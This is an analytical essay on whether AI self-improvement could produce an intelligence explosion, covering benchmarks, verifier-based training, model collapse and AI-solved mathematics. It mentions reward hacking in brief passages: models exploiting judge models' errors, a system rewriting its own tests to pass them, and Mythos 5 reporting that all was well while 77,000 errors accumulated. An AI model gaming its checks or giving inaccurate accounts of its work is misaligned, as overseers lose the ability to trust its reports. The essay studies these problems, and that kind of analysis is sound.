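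If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence reaches nearly eleven times its starting level after 25 generations. Chalmers also considers what happens if a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is still better than its designer and still designs a better successor, so Good's first two premises remain true, but intelligence never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Without the last premise, the total gain can therefore be small even if improvement never stops.

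Good's two sentences contain no argument for that premise, and it is clearly false for some self-improving software. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs by rewriting their code. Applied to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would find nothing left to improve.

Chalmers suggests that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to a larger gain in the next generation. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, a very large difference in output that came from a fairly small difference in design ability. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still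 available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

Thorstad is right that the example cannot support a claim about a long series of machines. He mainly argues that the claim that growth will be this rapid and sustained is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also expects ideas to become harder to find, which formal models of AI progress can represent as a number to estimate. Neither point rules out a long run of undiminished gains, and Chalmers's argument only requires the gains to last for enough generations to get far beyond human intelligence.

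Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each round takes. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which AI systems design faster processors and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the doubling well before then. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster may still get stuck on the same problems, only sooner.

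### One quantity or several

Calling a system "ten per cent more intelligent" assumes a scale, and the choice of scale can decide whether the argument succeeds. If intelligence doubles every round on one scale, it rises by a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale, which is a smaller percentage each time. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence.

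The sceptics' evidence also depends on the scale used. Thorstad cites research which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings and several other measures. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by about ten, so chess skill measured by the odds of winning has grown exponentially. Thorstad's other example is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

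In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests of reasoning, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His formula is essentially the ratio of the skill a system reaches at a task to its priors (the knowledge it started with) and experience (the practice it has had). Skill counts for more the less the task resembles anything the system has met before. The system's intelligence for a chosen range of tasks is the average of this ratio across them.

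A Go program that reaches the same strength as another after fewer games therefore counts as more intelligent, unless its programmers built in knowledge of Go. Extra practice can make a model more skilful while lowering its ratio of skill to practice.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) starts from the psychology of human abilities. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory, and compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in each. The models tested scored well in areas that rely heavily on knowledge but very poorly at storing new long-term memories.

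Under Chollet's definition, intelligence can grow as one quantity only after someone has chosen the range of tasks and how much each one counts. If intelligence is a profile of separate abilities, the total is an average, which can rise for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. For example, a model that gets better at understanding speech will score higher but will be no better at designing its successor. In people, mental abilities tend to correlate, which is why many psychologists believe a general factor underlies them. Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems.

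Good's argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, though it proves less without that assumption. Chalmers restates it for any self-amplifying ability, meaning one where an increase in the ability brings a proportionate increase in the power to create systems that have it. He suggests programming ability as a candidate. Other abilities will increase with the self-amplifying one only to the extent that they depend on it or correlate with it. Chalmers finds this easier to believe of scientific ability than of happiness.

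The profile is more useful for predicting which abilities a self-improvement loop will raise, because it can show programming improving quickly while memory stays poor. But it doesn't distinguish the ability to learn from prior training. A company could raise all ten scores by training a model on each area, and the model might still be slow to learn an eleventh.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Two years before he proposed his definition, Chollet wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

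Chollet's central claim is that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain is specialised for the problem of being human, and in an octopus's body it might not survive a few days. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have met few intellectual challenges and never have learned to read. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over the world. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, books and culture. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, which will be no more able than any one person to build a better AI alone. In his view, civilisation has long been improving itself in this way, and progress has been roughly linear because other parts of the system become bottlenecks.

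In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, by which they mean what an individual mind can do, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems belong to worlds without any order, unlike ours. He gives the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. Under a simple rule due to Laplace, the estimated chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the estimate will probably be near three quarters within about a dozen flips and near 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. The rule works about as well for a coin with any other bias.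 A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated.

So methods can be more or less general in any world that has patterns, which is enough to make general intelligence a matter of degree. But the coin also illustrates a limit that Yudkowsky does not dwell on. No learner, however intelligent, can reliably find the bias to within one per cent from a dozen flips, because the flips don't contain that much information. A system can become more efficient at learning only until it extracts all the information in its experience.

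Yudkowsky replies to the point about people with high IQs that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what is possible. Inferring a limit from those people, he argues, is like concluding from the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket that no human could reach the moon. His main example on culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything humanity knew about the game. He also thinks that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but they had only computers to work with, progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, which would still be a great deal.

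Chollet was right that culture carries much of what makes people capable, since a network that never saw any text would know almost nothing. But pretraining gives each new language model a large part of written culture from the start, while a child spends years learning a small part of it. Dependence on culture therefore slows progress between successive models much less than between human generations, at least for knowledge that somebody has written down.

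AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that AI can exceed human knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can do so in AI research. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. By contrast, testing a new training method may require a large experiment, and the result may not hold at another scale.

The two also disagree about whether self-improving processes grow quickly. Chollet says that in practice their growth is linear or levels off, and Yudkowsky says that a graph of world economic output refutes this. Output has grown exponentially, but population and capital also grew, so the graph doesn't show that a self-improving process speeds up when its outside inputs stay fixed. Yudkowsky shows that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but says he isn't trying to make the whole case for one. Neither side therefore gives grounds for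 claiming that the gains from self-improvement won't shrink.

### Recognising a more intelligent successor

A system that could build a more intelligent successor would also have to recognise that the successor was more intelligent. This is easy for a single task, where a program that produces the same output in half the time is better. According to Yampolskiy, no change to a general system is strictly an improvement, because the system gets better in some areas and worse in others. He asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. The system would also have to test intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem.

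An examiner has to recognize right answers, which it can sometimes do without being able to find them itself. A weak chess player can tell which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other, and a proof checker can verify proofs it could not have discovered. Where neither method is available, a less capable examiner may mark a better answer wrong. It may also favor a successor that has learned which answers the examiner rewards.

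A system cannot always verify how its successor will behave by reading the successor's code. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. Yampolskiy notes that the theorem applies to arbitrary programs, and that people or machines can design programs that are easier to judge. He also worries about small errors that do no harm at first but are hard to find, so they could build up over the generations until they affect the system's judgement of its own successors.

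Learning ability is especially hard to test repeatedly. A test of it has to be new to the learner, and it stops being new once developers or an automated loop start choosing versions by their scores on it. A later version that scores higher may have a better method of learning or may just be better prepared for that test.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is meant to measure learning directly. It consists of small computer games with no instructions. A model receives a grid of coloured cells and the moves it may make, and has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier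 Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues give the March and July figures for verified runs. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the foundation's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also notes that the perfect score required the adapted setup.

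In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the standard setup, lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game afresh. When OpenAI turned on the two settings, which it also uses in its products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

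Other harnesses produced even larger gains without changing the models' weights. Zeng and colleagues had models write out the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They report scores of about 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, when the best verified score on the hidden games was below 8 per cent. People can study the public games while they design a harness, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, much of what looked in the spring like an inability to learn was a failure to remember or organise what the model had found out.

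By Chollet's definition, the source of such help matters. A general memory is part of the learner, and people have one too. Instructions to treat a game as a set of rules to discover are closer to built-in knowledge of the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that mixes the two. Its agents test hypotheses with short bursts of moves and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the ideas they have ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model running on a single graphics card. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, but one of the selected submissions used weights from reinforcement learning on earlier attempts. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together rather than any single component.

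The setup cannot fully explain the results. The best score on the standard setup rose from 7.78 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, so the newer model itself was much better at these games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions needed. The model therefore learns from very little experience within a game.

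The score does not account for what players learned before the game. Human players bring years of experience with objects and games, and GPT-6 Astra brings its pretraining and whatever practice OpenAI gave it. ARC Prize tests the model on games that the developers have not seen, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on hidden tasks to limit overfitting and contamination. This makes it hard to memorise solutions, but a model can still practise on thousands of similar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but points out that outsiders know little about how it works or how robust its new ability is.

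The rise from under 1 per cent to 100 is therefore good evidence that models with suitable memory can now learn unfamiliar games efficiently. It is uncertain how much of the rise reflects a general improvement in learning, and a different kind of task would test that better than more games would. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals. It is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation in later benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer help with this on the adapted setup, because a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra that learned twice as efficiently would also score 100 per cent.

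## How task knowledge grows through practice, checking and data

In programming and mathematics, much of the recent growth in task knowledge came from reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model attempts each task many times, the verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The improved model then moves on to harder tasks.

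The tasks have to get harder because a model learns little from a task it always solves or always fails. When every attempt gets the same score, there are no better attempts for training to reinforce. The most useful tasks are those the model solves some of the time, and these change as it improves.

### From Go to code

The clearest historical case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. It started with the rules of the game and random play. Before each move, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used this output to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then brought the network's first choices closer to the moves the search had found, and its estimates closer to the games' results. The improved network guided a better search in the next games.

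Because the program played against itself, its opponent improved at the same rate it did, and nobody had to supply new tasks. Nobody had to mark the games either, because the rules determined who had won, regardless of how confident the network had been.

A language model doesn't have to start from random play, because pretraining has already made it fairly good at many tasks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge partly credits this for the success of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen. A model that wrote random symbols would almost never produce a working program, but a pretrained model succeeds often enough for training to begin.

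In STaR, an early version of the method, researchers had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Chen and colleagues call this recipe the backbone of later work. Its weakness is that faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer scores as well as sound reasoning. Scoring each step works better, but either people have to label the steps, which takes a lot of effort, or another model has to judge them.

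Models can also set their own problems. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a model takes two roles, one posing problems at the edge of what the other can solve, and both roles improve without any tasks written by people. This works well where a program can check the answers, but the problem-setter may settle on a narrow range of problems that happen to earn a reward, and the solver then runs out of new things to learn. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of coding models in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes to near zero, even though the rewards came from genuine checks.

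### A test with a fixed goal

Anthropic has tracked this kind of skill across models with one test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports a speedup of 69.61 times for the next model, Mythos 5.

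The model's weights stay the same during the test, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects what each new model had learned beforehand. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of better pretraining or a larger model. It also doesn't estimate how long a person would need to reach 52 times, so the human figure shows only that the models did better than a person does in a full day's work.

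This task knowledge can feed directly into the loop, because a company that trains models faster can spend the saved computing power on the next one. But a 52-fold speed-up on a small program does not mean that AI research goes 52 times faster. Experts have presumably worked hard on the code that trains leading models, so there is probably less left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that does arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half the possible efficiency, no amount of skill can more than double its speed.

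By September 2026, recent models had passed the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. The tests were no longer much use for judging how close a model was to replacing the company's researchers, so Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1.

### When checking is slow or impossible

Outside code and mathematics, a score may cost more, take longer to get or be less reliable. For example, a test suite might run in ten seconds, while a human grader might need ten minutes per answer and the value of a research programme might become clear only after five years.

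| Check | Scores it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 8,640 a day on one machine | Faults that no test covers |
| Human grader | 48 in an eight-hour day | Errors the grader cannot see |
| Result after five years | None until then | Which decisions led to the result |

A thousand machines could run more than eight million of these tests a day, while a thousand human graders would score 48,000 answers and cost far more. The graders' scores are still valuable because people can judge whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible, which a test suite usually can't check.

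The five-year result is the hardest to train on, even though it may be the one people care about most. Luck and thousands of decisions will have contributed to it, so it is unclear which decisions training should strengthen. The model that made them will also be long out of date.

Companies therefore look for a faster substitute, often a second model to judge the answers. According to Chen and colleagues, model judges agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers shown in a certain position and answers like their own. If a model is trained hard enough to raise such a judge's scores, the real quality of its answers improves for a while and then falls, because the model learns to exploit the judge's errors.

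A model's own judgement of its work is the easiest substitute for an outside check to obtain, but also the weakest. Rewarding a model for confidence strengthens the mistakes it is most sure about. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that when models revise their own text without outside feedback, the gains usually stop within a few rounds. In one experiment described by Chen and colleagues, models criticised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent. The amount rose again when the models received a single outside check in the third round.

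Reviewers can judge a research proposal years before anyone knows how much the work mattered. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, twelve leading models were consistently more optimistic than the reviewers. A loop that used one of these models as its only judge would therefore start by rewarding unsound research plans.

### How far human text can stretch

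Practice builds on pretraining, which needs a great deal of text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, for every weight in the model. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to the number of weights times tokens, so if both grow at the same rate, 100 times the computing power calls for 10 times the text.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, companies following the rule would need about 1.8 times as much text each year. The amount people write grows much more slowly, so a company that relied on fresh human text would eventually run short. Many companies use even more text than they would under the rule, up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

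Better methods can get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests ways to train models when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. One is to train several models, each with repeated passes over the same text, and combine their predictions. In a test of further training on an existing model, this did better with about 4 billion tokens than the standard method did with 73 billion, 17.5 times as much data.

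The models in these experiments were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the saving in text might not be as large at that scale. The method needs less text but more computing power, because it involves training several models, so it would suit a company whose supply of chips grows faster than its supply of text.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers can also work around the shortage with synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, such as worked solutions or explanations. Models that train on earlier models' output risk model collapse, in which they lose the rarer parts of what the earlier models had learned and eventually degenerate.

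Suppose a model uses a certain word one time in a hundred, and its successor learns from only 100 words of its output. The word has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in that sample. If it doesn't appear, the successor never uses it, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* notes that this would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly, because the fault is in the data.

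Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that sampling is only part of the trouble. Let *Q* be the old model's distribution of outputs and *R* the new model's. If the new model trains only to predict the old one's output, its expected loss is

H(*Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ *R*).

The first term is the unpredictability of the old model's output, which the new model can't change. The second measures how much the new model differs from the old one and is zero only when the two are identical. So even with unlimited samples and perfect training, the best possible result is an exact copy. Errors in training may make the new model different, but nothing in the process makes it better.

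A little outside data can change this. In a simple version of the problem, each new model is a blend of outside data and its predecessor, and each round closes a fraction of the gap between the model and the outside data equal to the outside data's share of the blend. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap eventually closes, even though the share falls towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The sum of the shares over all rounds therefore matters more than the share in any one round, provided the samples also grow fast enough to keep random errors small.

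Chen and colleagues attribute to Zenil the stronger claim that a loop degenerates whenever the outside share falls towards zero. The first series is a counterexample, and Zenil and colleagues now describe such formulations as too strong. They also note that collapse depends on how people run the loop. Adding synthetic data to the original data can prevent the damage that occurs when each generation's output replaces the earlier data.

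The argument therefore rules out steady improvement only for a model that learns solely by reproducing its own output. It does not rule out improvement through self-play in Go, where the program generates every game but the rules decide who wins. A model can also improve by writing proofs for a proof checker, timing its own code or running experiments, all without a person taking part. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment, a system that learned only from evidence it had generated became perfectly consistent with that evidence but no better on outside tests, while a system that received independently checked observations kept improving.

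Some results look like exceptions. Chen and colleagues describe a method that improved a model's programming by training it on its own samples, with no verifier or second model. But the method excluded the least likely continuations during sampling, so the new model learned from a filtered version of the old one's output. A crude rule like this can bring out skill the model already has, though nobody has established how far such gains can go.

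Zenil and colleagues also claim in their paper's title that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, their term for building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models, but the mathematics doesn't support a forecast. A neural network that builds and tests such models meets their definition, and they accept that leading developers have adopted some of this approach, naming Fable and Astra as examples. They raise a harder question about what happens when the checks have to change, because a system that rewrites its own tests may make them easier to pass.

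### Who makes the practice

To practise a task, a model needs an environment with a starting situation, tools, the task itself and a way to score the result. An agent that books travel might practise on a working copy of a booking website, with a program that checks whether it reserved the right room. Millidge describes companies paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and building close copies of sites such as Amazon and Airbnb. In 2025, Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

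Millidge took this as a reason to expect slower progress, because if experts have to cover every skill by hand, the models must still lack something essential about learning, and the work would be slow and extremely expensive. The argument is strongest for jobs whose practitioners know the standards but have mostly not written them down. For example, a copied accounting program is of little use until someone has specified what a good audit looks like.

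AI can take over some of this work, since an environment is mostly software. It can also make tasks that it cannot yet solve reliably. For example, a model can plant a bug in a working program, which is much easier than finding one, and the tests that passed before will show whether another model has repaired it. Similarly, in mathematics, a model can state a conjecture without knowing how to prove it, and a proof checker can verify any proposed proof.

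Writing the check is harder when there is no working program to start from. Chen and colleagues report that tests written by a model are often noisy and share the mistakes of the code it wrote with them. They also describe a benchmark of written guides for agents, in which human-written guides raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while model-written guides made no measurable difference. Several later systems try to close that gap by testing and revising the guides. If they succeed, a better model will also be a better source of practice for its successor, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

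### Better data or better algorithms

Millidge argues more broadly that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Choosing better text raises algorithmic efficiency just as a better learning method does. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls the term misleading for this reason.

Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a much stronger model from 2025. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical and attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Qwen3 was trained on more data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and may well be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. On this view, much of the recent gain is task knowledge in areas that companies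 chose to train for, and it is little evidence of whether models have become better learners.

However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better methods have the same effect as more data. If so, a shortage of data need not hold back progress, because improved methods will keep getting more out of the data available. The result on repeated passes shows that this can happen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also cites an outside estimate that the shift from ordinary models to ones that reason at length before answering brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. The shift also made the models more expensive to run.

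Neither side has the evidence to settle how much data and algorithms each contributed. Millidge admits to giving no detailed evidence, and the two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests changes to algorithms but not to datasets, so its figures for data come from other people's estimates. Millidge proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same computing power each time. The four results would show how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the design, at least for pretraining.

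Data probably explains more of the past gains than the phrase "algorithmic progress" suggests. But Millidge's examples are mostly from before reinforcement learning became so important, and in reinforcement learning, data and algorithms are hard to separate. A model that writes problems, solves them and trains on the checked solutions uses a better algorithm to produce new data. For recursive self-improvement, whether AI can do this work without waiting for people matters more than whether the gains come from data or algorithms.

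### Whether the gains carry over

Salvaggio argues that reinforcement learning with verifiers explains why models have improved so quickly at code and mathematics, and that this progress does not show they are improving at the other skills they would need to improve themselves. This reasoning is sound, because training against a test suite rewards programs that work, and a model could become excellent at writing such programs while remaining poor at deciding which ones are worth writing.

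There are some signs that training on tasks with checkable results also improves skills that the checks don't measure. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code, but by mid-2026 they thought it was roughly as good. Test suites don't measure readability, although Anthropic may have trained for it in other ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These achievements are much broader than passing coding tests, but most of them could still be checked by something outside the model.

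Where no such check exists, progress has been slower. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that models' performance in real use tends to lag behind their results on well-specified, measurable tasks. Biologists who worked with Mythos 5 found that it reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an approach they considered new. In September, Anthropic found the same weakness in Mythos 5.1, which tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar finding from November that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were.

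Models can also fail to check their own work when checking would be easy. While monitoring a software release, Mythos 5 searched for only one type of error and reported that all was well as 77,000 errors of another type piled up. In training, someone else usually provides the verifier, and a model that does well there may still be careless about setting up its own checks.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that models are getting better at every narrow task involved in building a leading model, but that friction appears when people combine these tasks. It therefore predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

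Salvaggio's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that current training alone will produce a system that can run all of AI research. It is a weaker reason to doubt that progress will speed up, since much of the work of building AI can be checked and people can keep making the other decisions. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where checking an idea takes many more.

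## Which scientific knowledge comes from reasoning and which needs observation

How far AI systems could extend scientific knowledge by reasoning alone depends on how much of science can be confirmed without observation. A proof checker can confirm a new theorem this way, but no program can confirm a claim about how the ocean stores heat unless somebody has measured the ocean.

### Dietterich's four steps

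In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complains that philosophical discussions of AI tend to treat pure reasoning as enough to expand knowledge. He argues that an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident and would need a system that could repeatedly carry out four steps.

1. Experiment on the world, because otherwise the system cannot learn more than people already know.
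2. Discover simplifying structure, meaning regularities that offer a shortcut through problems too large to solve by trying every possibility.
3. Design new computing methods, both hardware and algorithms, that exploit those discoveries.
4. Grant the results autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the steps and produce more powerful successors.

In 2015, Dietterich thought the first and third steps were clearly feasible, but knew of no system that had carried out the fourth. He considers only the fourth step dangerous, so he would control the process there by limiting what a new system may use, as engineers already do when they test new devices.

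The first two steps determine how far knowledge can grow. Dietterich supports the first step by pointing out that science advances almost entirely by collecting evidence for and against hypotheses, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and engineers test prototypes. He makes exceptions for mathematics and some parts of physics, where reasoning alone can be enough. When he wrote, most recent advances in AI had reproduced human knowledge rather than extended it, so these exceptions made little practical difference.

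### How large the exceptions have become

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Engineers and forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe moving fluids. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

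According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The agents did no experiments on fluids, but they relied heavily on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their layers added up to a force that was not smooth, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. People at OpenAI also moved agents from other problems and passed ideas between groups.

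Less famous problems need far fewer resources. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. It reports that 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs and that only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements rather than searching for exceptions to them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important of all.

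By early December, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, considers the leading systems superhuman at finding such solutions. Still, more than nine in ten of the problems in OpenAI's October collection remained unsolved. The agents that failed lacked an idea, or enough time to find one, rather than measurements.

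The exception for physics is narrower and covers cases where physicists know the laws but have not worked out what follows from them. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, derives a consequence of known equations. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the proof also identifies a place where the equations must stop describing real fluids. It does not show what a real fluid, which consists of molecules, would do there.

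In quantum optics, this kind of reasoning has already led to new experiments. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs that design experimental set-ups no physicist had found, for example to produce complicated forms of entanglement. Laboratories have built many of these set-ups. The programs can design them because quantum theory predicts how light will behave in a set-up nobody has tried.

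### What the new 3-SAT algorithm changes

In his second step, Dietterich points out that nearly all interesting reasoning problems, including proving theorems and working out the structures of molecules, are "NP-hard". As far as anyone knew, the computation needed to solve such problems grew exponentially with their size. An explosion would therefore require a system that kept finding shortcuts, unless the accepted view of computational complexity was wrong, as part of it turned out to be in October 2026.

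The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B or not C", the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which is about a billion for 30 variables and twice as many for 31. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, is that no method can avoid this exponential growth. A better method might reduce the exponent from *n* to some fraction of *n*, but not below a certain fixed fraction.

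OpenAI's system refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, is at most a constant times

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*).

The part after the multiplication sign shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic had found its own refutation, and according to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the main algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

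The change is large for theory because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, if the hypothesis held, no method could find a group of *k* people in a network who all know each other much faster than by checking every group of that size. Such results may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

It is still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The new algorithm is much slower than that. It also doesn't help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity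 theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he does not expect people or machines to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime.

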